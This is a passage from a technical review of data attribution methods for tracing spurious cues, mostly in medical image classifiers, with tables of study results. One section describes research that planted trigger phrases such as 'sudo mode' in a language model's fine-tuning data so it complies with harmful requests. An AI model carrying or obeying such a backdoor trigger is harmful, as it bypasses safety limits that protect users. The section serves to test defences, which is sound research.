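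Experiments by Yolcu and colleagues also raise doubts about gradient cosine. The researchers planted a visual cue in some training images of one class, then checked whether attribution ranked these images highest for test images that the network misclassified because of the cue. On a dataset of animal photographs, their own method did this perfectly, while gradient cosine and most of the other methods failed almost completely. Heatmaps of the top-ranked images can't show the cue if none of those images contain it. Compressing the gradients to 128 random dimensions may have hurt gradient cosine. The researchers' own method depended heavily on one setting. On handwritten digits, it failed at the three values in their main comparison and succeeded only at a much smaller one. An engineer who doesn't know the cue would have no way to choose that value.

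*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach that uses learned features instead of pixels, for models that take both images and text. The method trains a sparse autoencoder, which describes the model's activations using a few active features at a time, and encourages each feature to respond to one connected region of the image. It then uses EK-FAC to divide a training example's influence among these features, and each feature's share among image tiles and words. An engineer might see which feature made a training X-ray influential, and the region and phrase where that feature was active.

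Yao and colleagues tested the features by removing the 256 most influential ones from a model that answers questions about images. This changed 38.3% of the answers, compared with 8.3% after removing the 256 most active ones. The features therefore matter to the model's answers, but the test doesn't show that the highlighted training regions taught the model to use them. Yao and colleagues planted no cue, and they leave stronger comparisons with retraining to future work.

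*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) matches regions of generated images to regions of training images without using the model, so it can't show what a particular model relies on.

An engineer who already suspects a cue can look for its location without tracing it to training images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) compare saliency maps from three networks: the one under examination, one trained to predict the suspected attribute, and one trained for the original task on data balanced for that attribute. They divide each map into a grid and rank the cells. A cell supports the suspicion if the first two networks' maps match there in a way that the third's doesn't explain. They then group test images with similar patterns, because an average over the whole dataset can hide a cue that appears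 in only some images. They caution that cues linked to demographic attributes can be too diffuse to assign to any consistent region.

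## Confounding cues in medical images

Doctors, technicians and machines leave traces on medical images, and many of these traces correlate with the diagnosis. Some appear in one place, like the hospital tag on the knee films, but others affect the whole image, so a map of regions can't isolate them. The table draws on the reviews of earlier work in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) and *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025).

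| Cue | Why it goes with the label | Extent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain on an X-ray | It treats a collapsed lung | Local | Both |
| Laterality marks on an X-ray | Hospitals mark their films differently | Local | Achara and colleagues |
| Ink and rulers on skin images | Doctors mark and measure suspicious lesions | Local | Lin and colleagues |
| Text and calipers on ultrasound | Operators add them to particular views of the body | Local | Lin and colleagues |
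| Signs of movement in an MRI scan | Tremor or dementia makes it hard to lie still | Global | Lin and colleagues |
| Hospital or scanner | Hospitals differ in equipment and in how many patients are ill | Global | Both |
| Sex or race of the patient | Some diseases are more common in some groups | Usually diffuse | Both |

*Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images* (2023) reports that pen marks and rulers confounded skin lesion diagnosis even in a network approved as a medical device.

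The link between a natural cue and the label can be fairly loose. *Global Saliency* (2019) describes a set of 12,563 skin photographs, many with ink marking where to take a biopsy. Ink appeared on 58% of the melanomas, 48% of the ordinary moles and 76% of the actinic keratoses, which are rough patches from sun damage. Cues that researchers plant usually match the label much more closely.

Lin and colleagues tested whether calipers and text also mislead segmentation networks, which outline organs instead of naming a diagnosis. They trained a network on ultrasound images from late pregnancy, then digitally removed the marks from the test images. The overlap between the network's outlines and a doctor's (100 is perfect) fell from 77.0 to 70.9 for the fetal head and by 2 to 4.5 points for the other three views. They also ran the network on videos in which an operator froze the picture and then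 added the marks. The predicted outlines changed as the marks were added, which is good evidence that the network relied on them, because nothing else in the picture changed.

Scanner and hospital effects are harder to remove. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) cites a study of brain MRI in which scanner differences remained after harmonization, the standard processing for removing them. It also cites work on tissue slides in which measured accuracy was too high when the same hospitals supplied both training and test images.

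The strength of an MRI scanner's magnetic field is an extreme case. It affects the entire image, so even a perfectly accurate heatmap would have no particular region to highlight. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) shows breast scans from 1.5-tesla and 3-tesla machines that a person cannot tell apart. A ranking of training images might work better, because an engineer could look up which scanner produced the top-ranked images and compare its share of those images with its share of the whole training set.

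Conversely, a heatmap may highlight a local mark even if the network ignores it. Many images in HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset, have a ruler in the upper right corner. *CAMEO* (2026) found that the saliency method Grad-CAM++ consistently highlights this ruler. The paper attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

Adebayo and colleagues measured how often explanations mislead in this way, and whether they help someone who has not been told about the cue. The three tasks were judging a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and identifying ten breeds of dog. In each task, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to images of one class only. On the hand radiographs, the tag "MGH" marked children who had not reached puberty.

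They then used the test described at the start, with its thresholds of 85% and 10%, to confirm which networks were defective, meaning that they relied on the cue, and which were normal. With both kinds of network available, they could make three comparisons:

- **Known cue.** Take the defective network's explanation of an image with the cue, and compare it with an ideal explanation that shows only the cue. High similarity means the method can confirm a suspicion.
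- **Unknown cue.** Compare the two networks' explanations of an image without the cue. High similarity means that nothing would alert an engineer who has only ordinary images.
- **False alarm.** Compare the two networks' explanations of an image with the cue. High similarity means that the method may blame the cue even when the network ignores it.

They measured similarity for saliency maps with an index that is close to 0 for unrelated images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four saliency methods on the hand radiographs.

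| Comparison | Tag | Blurred background |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

Saliency could thus confirm that a network used the tag, but not that it used the blur. The paper's appendix lists much higher values for the blur, 0.49 to 0.92, apparently for the same comparison, so the size of this difference is uncertain. False alarms were common. Guided backpropagation, the best method for confirming the tag, also gave the most similar maps for the defective and the normal network.

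The results for an unknown cue are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no conclusive warning, yet for three of the four methods the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. That difference can't be interpreted without knowing how much the maps of two normal networks differ, which the paper does not report. In any case, the engineer with the knee network has no normal network to compare it with.

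### Influence rankings under the same tests

Influence functions are unreliable for deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues computed the rankings on a linear classifier trained to imitate each network. They gave the classifier the network's internal representations, compressed to 1,000 numbers per image. The classifier's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's. Because the rankings were computed on the classifier, they describe the network only as far as the two agree.

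When the test image contained the cue, more training images with the cue appeared near the top of the rankings for the defective networks than for the normal ones. This was true of the tag, the stripes and even the blur, which saliency had missed. When the test image lacked the cue, a statistical test found no difference between the two kinds of network, so the engineer would get no warning from the ranking for an untagged image.

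The positive result is weaker than it sounds because the score is the share of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, whether or not those images contain the cue. If every film of a child before puberty has the tag, a ranking full of such films is also full of tags, but a network that had learned the anatomy perfectly would produce a similar ranking. Telling whether the network relied on the tag or the anatomy would require a class in which only some films have the tag, to see whether those films rank higher.

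Adebayo and colleagues warn that the measure could also give false confidence in a defective network. People normally take a high share of same-class images as a sign that a network has learned sensible similarities, but here the share rose because the network was defective.

They then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some defective and some normal. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half the conditions included an explicit warning that the model might rely on spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

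| Explanation shown | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad saliency | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Participants who saw influence rankings gave a median rating of 3 in every condition. They rated the defective model lower than participants who saw only its predictions did, but without a warning they were just as hesitant about the normal model. The rankings seem to have made people more doubtful in general without helping them tell the two models apart. Medians on a five-point scale can hide small differences, but a small difference would not be enough for an engineer deciding whether to deploy a network.

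People rejected the defective model only when they were given both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept. The user has to supply example images of the concept, so TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone has thought of it. A variant called ACE makes its own concepts by cutting images into segments. When Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, the segmentation isolated the tag in 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

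### Scoring the training data of medical models

Some recent work has scored medical training data without planting a visible cue. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) looked for wrong labels in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. They changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) to negative and trained a network to recognize the condition. They then averaged each training image's influence over all the test images the network misclassified, using only the last layer's curvature to save computation.

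In a trial run on handwritten 4s and 9s, one threshold on the method's scores flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. On the X-rays, images with changed labels also tended to score as more harmful, but the two groups overlapped much more. For the one misclassified X-ray that the paper shows in detail, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels.

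Jørgensen and colleagues consider this clearly better than chance, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They treat 20% of all training labels as wrong, when only 20% of the positive ones were. If positives and negatives were equally common, about one in six of the images labeled negative would have a changed label. Ten images drawn at random from that group would include three or more changed ones about 22% of the time. The averages over the whole training set are better evidence than this example.

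The study therefore found planted label errors rather than a confounder. The paper defines labeling bias as mistakes that fall unevenly on different groups of patients, but the study tested a simpler form, changing the labels of a random selection from one class. Some of the most harmful X-rays had odd patterns or artifacts that might have been worth investigating as possible cues, but the study did not investigate them.

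In *GRASP-PsONet*, Pal, Kamran and colleagues (2025) aimed to remove images that reinforce spurious correlations. Their network grades psoriasis, a skin disease, as mild, moderate or severe from 46 photographs that patients take with a phone at each study visit. Lighting, background and camera vary, and dermatologists do not always agree on the grade, so spurious cues and unreliable labels are both likely.

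They worked through the following steps:

1. Find the validation visits that the network grades wrongly. There were nine, out of 64.
2. From each of these visits, take the photograph to which the network gave the most weight.
3. Score every training photograph against it with a version of TracIn, which sums gradient dot products.
4. Remove the highest-scoring 100 to 500 training photographs for each of the nine, and retrain.

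The table gives the AUC on 170 test visits for two types of network, using the first dermatologist's grades.

| Training photographs removed | ConvNeXT | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 2.8% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5.6% | 0.88 | – |
| 8.2% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10.8% | 0.85 | – |
| 13.3% | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Removing 8.2% was best for ConvNeXT, and removing more made it worse than the original. The vision transformer was still improving at 13.3%. At 8.2%, ConvNeXT's AUC rose for the second dermatologist's grades too, from 0.86 to 0.89, but a standard measure of agreement with that dermatologist fell slightly. Almost all of the gain was in patients with lighter skin, for whom the AUC rose from 0.847 to 0.905, compared with 0.876 to 0.880 for patients with darker skin.

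These results do not show that the removed photographs taught the network a spurious cue. Pal and colleagues did not retrain after removing the same number of random photographs, so part of the gain could come from training on a different set. They also did not name a cue or change one in the test images to see whether the network relied on it less. Their evidence for spurious correlations is that heatmaps of some high-influence photographs highlighted irrelevant regions. Their description of the scores is also confusing. They define influence as a reduction in the validation loss, which would make the highest-scoring photographs helpful, but they call the ones they removed harmful.

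A separate experiment used self-influence, the effect of a training example on its own loss, to look for unreliable grades. Self-influence tends to be high for mislabeled and unusual examples. Two dermatologists gave conflicting grades to about 16 of 100 visits. Checking the 30 visits with the highest self-influence would have found 90.3% of these conflicts, according to the paper. This is useful for choosing which images to regrade, but a conflict between two experts may mean that the case is borderline, not that the label is wrong. The psoriasis study found unhelpful photographs and disputed labels but did not identify a confounder.

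Snel and Schulz (2026), in *Attributing Cohen's d*, provide the control that the psoriasis study lacks. They studied models that predict age from brain scans or blood chemistry. Researchers train such models on healthy people and read a prediction well above a patient's real age as a sign of disease. But the training set may include people with undiagnosed illness. If some have untreated diabetes, the model learns to treat signs of high blood sugar as normal variation.

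Snel and Schulz therefore used Cohen's d as the validation target instead of a loss. Here, d measures how well the age gap separates patients from healthy controls, and is the difference between the two groups' average gaps divided by their pooled standard deviation. They used ridge regression on 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They computed the scores on half of the patients and controls, dropped the 10% of training subjects whose removal should raise d most, and measured d on the other half.

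| Disease | Model input | d, full training set | d, flagged 10% removed | d, random 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Blood | 0.601 | 1.439 | 0.603 |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood | 0.359 | 0.919 | 0.358 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Brain scan | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.665 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | Brain scan | 0.333 | 0.384 | 0.333 |

Removing random people changed almost nothing, so the gains came from the choice of whom to remove. The scores were also accurate. Ridge regression is simple enough to retrain with each person left out in turn, and a ranking based on this exact method chose the same people except for fewer than 50 of about 4,000.

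For diabetes, the people removed had higher HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar that was not given to the model. This supports the idea that some had undiagnosed diabetes, which would make the finding a kind of label error, with ill people labeled as healthy. But the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations, so most of them probably had normal blood sugar. For kidney disease, the same health markers did not explain which people were removed, and the largest difference was in ethnicity. Snel and Schulz say they cannot tell whether this reflects illness or a fairness problem.

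The better target also depended on the size of the validation set. With only 84 patients, as for multiple sclerosis, the average age gap was a better target than d, because d requires an estimate of the spread within each group and that estimate was too noisy. With 1,000 patients, d was slightly better. The models used measurements taken from the scans, not pixels, so the method could not have identified a region of an image.

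### Looking for the cue without scoring training images

Other methods compare networks instead of examining the training images. Achara and colleagues (2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares the saliency maps of three networks: the one under examination, one that predicts the suspected attribute, and a balanced network. Their later work on groups of images extends this method. OSCAR takes the median rank of each region over the whole test set. From these ranks it computes a partial correlation, which measures how far the first two networks favor the same regions beyond what the balanced network explains.

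One test used chest X-rays from CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the cue for pleural effusion. Of 10,000 training images, 4,975 showed women with an effusion, 4,975 showed men without one, and only 50 were counterexamples, split evenly between men with an effusion and women without. The partial correlation for one type of network was about 0.9, and it fell toward zero as the researchers added counterexamples to the training set. But sex was almost as easy to read from the internal representations of a network trained on balanced data (AUC 0.909) as from those of the biased network (0.924). A network can thus encode an attribute without relying on it much, which is a reason to be careful with methods that only test whether a network encodes the attribute.

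The map of responsible regions was diffuse. Achara and colleagues suggest that the shadow of breast tissue, which is spread over much of a chest X-ray, may be part of the cue. Using the map to suppress the suspicious regions did little to improve accuracy on the worst group, which rose from 25.9% to 30.3% for one network and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% for another. On photographs of faces, where the signs of gender are more localized, the same procedure raised the first network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%.

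OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute and images aligned well enough that a given region shows the same thing in each. Achara and colleagues explain in the 2026 follow-up that a region can count toward the shared pattern because it ranks unexpectedly low in both networks, so a bright cell in OSCAR's maps is not always one that both networks use.

*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines the attention heads of a single vision transformer, the components that determine which parts of an image it combines. One head concentrated on the corners, where annotations usually appear, in 79% of 200 chest X-rays from the NIH. Two other vision transformers had similar heads. Attention to a mark shows that its content enters the computation, but testing whether the diagnosis depends on the mark would require changing it.

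*Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) comes closer to data attribution. It starts with skin images that have dark corners, hair, ink or other suspicious features, and lists the images that the network represents most similarly. For dark corners, these also included images with gel bubbles, ink marks or large lesions, so the network had apparently learned to detect an oval outline, whatever produced it. A person checking only for dark corners would have missed this cue. But similarity does not show which images caused the network to respond to ovals, and the researchers had to choose the starting images with particular cues in mind.

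### Datasets that could provide a test

No published study appears to have used data attribution to trace a naturally occurring confounder in medical images to the training images responsible for it. Bacha and George tested their heatmaps of training images on everyday photographs. Several medical datasets now have documented spurious cues and could support such a test, some better than others.

Won and colleagues built SpurBreast from MRI scans of more than 900 breast cancer patients. The task is to identify which slices contain a tumor. They considered over 100 features of the patients and scans, and built training and validation sets in which a feature matched the label perfectly. The test set came from 150 randomly chosen patients. The table gives accuracy for two types of network.

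| Feature tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (largest training set) | 76–79% | 82% (ResNet-50) |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52–55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% | 52% |

The model relied entirely on field strength and orientation, and ten repetitions with different patients gave the same result. Ethnicity and menopausal status matched the label just as well but harmed the model much less, presumably because they are harder to learn from a scan.

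The perfect match between tumors and scanner strength is a drawback for testing attribution. Every training slice with a tumor comes from a 1.5-tesla scanner, so any method that ranks tumor slices highly would seem to have found the cue, as happened with the class-based measure for the hospital tag. The training set also has no counterexamples to rank. Researchers could fix this by adding some tumor slices from 3-tesla scanners. They would also have to remember that the orientation cue comes from flipping images, not from the clinic.

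ConfDerm, from *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (2023), has a similar limitation. It contains 3,576 real skin images in five subsets, each with a cue such as rulers, hair or dark borders. In the dark-border subset, for example, all the benign training images have dark borders and none of the benign test images do.

Datasets where the cue occurs naturally and has its own labels would make a more realistic test. *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) provides hand-drawn outlines of the ink marks in ISIC 2019, a large set of skin images, so one could measure how much of a heatmap falls on the ink. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used radiology reports from another collection to train a network to recognize chest drains, then used the network to label the NIH X-rays. Those labels will contain some errors, but the drains and their link to collapsed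 lungs occur naturally in the data.

With the drain labels, an engineer could score each training image by how much it helps a network detect the collapsed lungs it misses when there is no drain. If the network relies on drains, training images of collapsed lungs with a drain should help less than those without one. Comparing only images with the same diagnosis would avoid confusing the effect of the diagnosis with that of the drain. She could then retrain the network once without the flagged images and once without the same number of random images that also show a drain and a collapsed lung. Erasing the drains from test images would show which of the two retrained networks relies on them less.

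## How often the flagged data are the responsible data

Researchers count successes in different ways, so there is no single figure for how often the flagged data are the responsible data. Some check whether the top-ranked examples contain a cue they planted themselves. Others retrain the model to see whether the attribution scores predicted the result. The same method can do well on one test and badly on another.

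### What the tests measure

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at k | Count how many of the k highest-ranked training examples contain the cue | The ranking favors examples with the cue |
| Leave-one-out agreement | Retrain without one example at a time, and correlate the changes in validation loss with the scores | The scores predict the effects of single examples |
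| Linear datamodeling score (LDS) | Retrain on many random subsets, and correlate the outputs with predictions made from the scores | The scores predict the effects of random changes to the training set |
| Removal | Retrain without the flagged examples and, separately, without as many random ones | The flagged examples together contribute to the behavior |

Precision at k takes the least work because it requires no retraining. But it counts every example with the cue as a hit, whether or not the model learned the cue from it. An image of a healthy knee with the hospital tag would count as much as a tagged image of an arthritic knee, although the healthy image trains the network not to use the tag. Counting only aligned examples, where the cue appears with the label it predicts, would avoid this.

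The LDS is more practical than leaving out one example at a time, because researchers can test many scores with each retrained model. They predict the output of a model trained on a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs across the subsets.

However, a high LDS is little evidence that a method can find the data responsible for a common cue. Suppose 500 of 5,000 training films have the tag. A random half of the films will contain about 250 tagged films, give or take 11, so the tag stays on roughly 10% of the films in every subset. The engineer wants to know what would happen if the tagged arthritic knees were gone, but none of the random subsets comes close to removing them all.

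Researchers can test directly whether the flagged examples make a model rely on a spurious cue by removing them and retraining. The test requires measuring that reliance as well as accuracy, because deleting mislabeled examples can also raise accuracy. It can still miss an effect if similar examples remain in the data, and attribution scores can greatly understate the effect of removing a group of examples.

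*quanda* (2024) describes a software toolkit that runs such tests on different attribution methods. Its documentation page *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* distinguishes tests that compare attributions with the results of retraining from tests of how useful attributions are for a task, most often finding mislabeled examples. The *Benchmarks Tutorial* includes a shortcut-detection test on handwritten digits. The benchmark supplies the trained network and the data, so every method explains the same model.

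### Precision needs a base rate

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports a precision that looks high by itself. The researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting all the birds onto skies and all the dogs onto a bamboo forest. The network still classified pictures of sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy when there was no animal in them, which showed that it relied on the backgrounds.

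They then computed influence scores for 50 test inputs with these backgrounds. On average, 91% of the 86 training images with the highest scores (the top 1% of 8,600) had the spurious background, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

The paper gives no base rate, but half of its training images show birds and half show dogs, so each background appears in 50% of them. If a hit means an image with the same background as the test input, a random ranking would score 50%, and 91% is less than twice that.

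Even the improvement over 50% may not be due to the background. Every bird is pictured against the sky, so a method that simply returned images of the same class would score 100%. The later study of radiographs has the same problem.

Class can have a large effect even in a less extreme example. Suppose half of the knee films show arthritis, and the tag is on 90% of the arthritic knees and 10% of the healthy ones. The tag is then on half of all films. When the network misclassifies a healthy knee, the most harmful training films will mostly show arthritic knees, whatever the network has learned. A random selection of arthritic knees would give a precision of 90%. The right base rate is therefore the cue's frequency among training examples with the same label as the retrieved ones. Here that is 90%, which leaves little room to do better.

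The same appendix has stronger evidence that influence scores can find label errors. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and ranked the training images by self-influence. On average, a mislabeled image was 11% of the way down this ranking, compared with 50% in a random order. Saliency maps, by contrast, highlighted the spurious backgrounds but were little help with label errors, because an image's map looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one.

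Adebayo and colleagues call influence functions promising for both tasks and caution that confirming this would take much more testing.

### Removing a property and searching for it

A stronger test first establishes which examples taught the model something. Sindlinger and colleagues did this in November 2026 with small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose four grammatical patterns and a set of facts, and proceeded in three steps:

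1. Find the sentences with a given property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and remove them from the training text.
2. Train one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. Keep only the test sentences that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Score a sample of about five million training sentences for the full model, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences have the property.

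The test sentences came in pairs, one correct and one incorrect, and the main ranking used the difference between their influence scores. The table compares the best precision at 10 among the influence methods with that of BM25, a keyword search.

| Property | Correct and incorrect versions | Best precision at 10 | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 86% | Worse |
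| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | About equal |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | Up to 51% | Worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed text collection | "Paris is in France" / "Paris is in Germany" | 35% | Worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | As above | 26% | Worse |

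BM25 probably did so well on reflexives because the two versions differ only in the pronoun. The difference between their keyword scores depends only on whether a training sentence contains "himself" or "herself", and almost any sentence with one of these words has the property. The influence methods used the same pair, but most of their top ten results were other sentences. On average, K-FAC and the gradient dot product did not even favor sentences with reflexives over the rest of the text.

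Contrasting the correct sentence with the incorrect one was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. For the other two patterns and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave much the same ranking. An engineer who doesn't know what the model has learned can't write the incorrect sentence, and so can't use the contrast.

Most of the retrieved sentences that lacked the grammatical pattern being tested were still partly relevant to it. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" also shows that a later word has to match the subject. Some sentences retrieved for negative polarity items had a negation but no polarity item. All of these count as misses in the precision score, although the model may well have learned from them. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without them, but Dai and colleagues retrained without similar indirect evidence and found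 that accuracy fell.

For factual questions, 66% of the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the fact's two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The model may answer such questions partly by favoring names it has seen often. If so, sentences with a single name are responsible for some of its answers.

The known answers are also less certain for facts than for grammar. Of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, the full model had learned about 660. The filtered model got 261 of these wrong, but it got roughly 160 others right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the removal of competing answers. With "Warsaw" gone from the text, for example, a model is less likely to name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Since they trained only one model of each kind, some of the losses and gains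 may be due to chance. For some of the 261 facts, then, there may be no responsible sentences for the method to find.

The design would suit spurious cues well. An engineer could train one network on all the knee films and another on only the untagged ones, confirm that only the first relies on the tag, and check whether attribution finds the tagged arthritic knees. For contrast, she could use the same test film with and without the tag.

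The precision figures apply less well to spurious cues, since the grammatical patterns are genuine features of English. Every sentence with a correct reflexive supports the same rule, while tagged films can train the network to use the tag or to ignore it. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose properties that a model could plausibly learn from specific sentences. A spurious correlation depends on the whole dataset, because the tag predicts arthritis only if healthy knees mostly lack it. The untagged healthy knees are therefore partly responsible, but a search for the tag would miss them.

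Two of the findings probably apply to cues. If a cue is a fixed word, an ordinary word search may find its training examples better than influence scores do. If the cue is a small part of the input, the validation target may need a matched pair to isolate it.

### Gradient size as a rival explanation

Even a precision far above the base rate may be unrelated to the behavior under study. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* showed this in October 2026 with BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for models trained by reinforcement learning. It used GRPO, a method in which a language model writes several answers, called rollouts, to each prompt, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

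The planted behavior was to reply "QZXBT" to prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz". The model first saw ten examples of this. Then, early in reinforcement learning, some answers containing "QZXBT" received a bonus. Attribution had to find the answers that received this bonus.

In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the rewarded answers lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random answers changed nothing, so the training data did contain a real cause to find.

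The table shows results from three runs that differed only in their random seed. The first three rows use one gradient for each training step and give the precision at k, where k is the number of rewarded answers. The next two use one gradient for each answer and give the AUC for distinguishing answers that show the behavior from other answers to the same prompt, after adjusting for fluency. The last two give the cosine similarity between the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens and two validation targets.

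| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Precision, gradient length only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Precision expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| AUC, gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| AUC, gradient length only | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |
| Token cosine, target from real answers | 0.230 | 0.114 | 0.295 |
| Token cosine, target from an artificial answer | −0.027 | 0.002 | −0.111 |

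Ranking by gradient cosine and ranking by gradient length were each more than four times as precise as chance, even though gradient length uses no validation target and so contains no information about the behavior. In GRPO, a group of answers with equal rewards produces no gradient. The bonus made rewards unequal, so steps with large gradients tended to be the ones with bonuses. Within the early period when training gave bonuses, no method did clearly better than chance, which was unavoidable because all the answers in a step shared one gradient.

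Computing a separate gradient for each whole answer did not solve the problem. Direction and length each beat chance in two of three runs, but not the same two. When the second run's model generated a new batch of answers, the AUC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, indistinguishable from chance. A single experiment could therefore have suggested either that direction beats chance or that it doesn't.

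Fluency, the average probability the model gives to an answer's words, was another rival explanation. By this stage, 82% to 93% of the answers contained "QZXBT", so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Before the adjustment, fluency alone separated the answers at least as well as any gradient score from the same batch.

Only the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens pointed in a consistent direction in all three runs, and only when the target used the token as it appeared in the model's own answers. Targets with the token artificially placed at the start of a reply were useless or slightly misleading. The gradients of the many other tokens in the whole answer seem to hide the signal, much as Yu and colleagues found for facts in long documents. However, a consistent direction doesn't show that token scores can pick out the responsible answers. The paper describes this result as a lead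 rather than a validated method, and the behavior was a single token in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The comparison with gradient length is just as useful outside reinforcement learning. In the ridge model, the counterexample's gradient is about eight times as long as an aligned example's, so ranking by length alone would put it first, as the influence score does. If influence functions ranked the tagged healthy knees at the top, a researcher would need to check whether ranking all the films by loss did the same.

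### Planted triggers and lookalike examples

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran a test that resembles shortcut detection. They planted trigger phrases, such as "sudo mode", in fine-tuning data so that a language model would comply with harmful requests containing them. Given one of these compliant responses, an attribution method had to find the training examples with the same trigger. In other tests, the method had to find harmful examples among harmless ones, or examples of the same category as the test example.

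The table shows the percentage of the n highest-ranked training examples that come from the right group for Llama 2 7B, where n is the number of training examples in that group. LiSSA and DataInf are influence functions that approximate the curvature in different ways. Representation similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts and uses no gradients. The chance levels are based on the assumption that categories and triggers are equally common.

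| Task | Chance | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 50 | 65.4 | 65.5 | 58.8 | 97.9 |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 25 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 49.7 |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 8 | 13.4 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.3 |
| Five emotions | 20 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 27.5 | 48.0 |
| Ten sentence transformations | 10 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 24.4 | 98.3 |
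| Ten types of math problem | 10 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 100 |
| Three triggers | At most 33 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 35.4 | 99.1 |
| Five triggers | At most 20 | 24.8 | 24.9 | 26.9 | 91.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that influence functions perform poorly in most settings and get worse as harmful examples become rarer. Compared with the base rates, their results support only the first conclusion. The dot product was weak throughout, finding about 1.3 times as many harmful examples as expected by chance when they made up half or a quarter of the data, and about 1.7 times as many when they made up 8%. The math problems are a clear exception because all the methods worked on them.

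Representation similarity did far better, but the test favors it. A training example counts as right if it has the same trigger or category as the test example, and similar texts tend to have similar representations. Li and colleagues did not retrain without the retrieved examples. They did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected, and representation similarity's selections gave the best models for emotions and sentence transformations. This shows that the selected examples are good training data for the task, but examples of the right category would be good training data anyway.

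Yu and colleagues got the opposite result. In their tests on invented facts, representation similarity performed poorly throughout, while EK-FAC found a fair share of the right documents. They had deliberately worded the test questions differently from the documents that stated the facts. Similarity seems to work only when the responsible examples look like the test example.

Similarity could either find or miss the training films that led a network to rely on a hospital tag, depending on the error being traced. When the network misclassifies a healthy knee with the tag, tagged arthritic knees may well have similar representations. When it misses arthritis in a knee without the tag, there is no reason to expect similarity to retrieve the tagged films, although the network learned to rely on the tag from them. Gradient-based scores may fail even when the tag is present, since gradient cosine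 failed in Yolcu and colleagues' test although the test images contained the cue.

### Sources of error and the dispute over them

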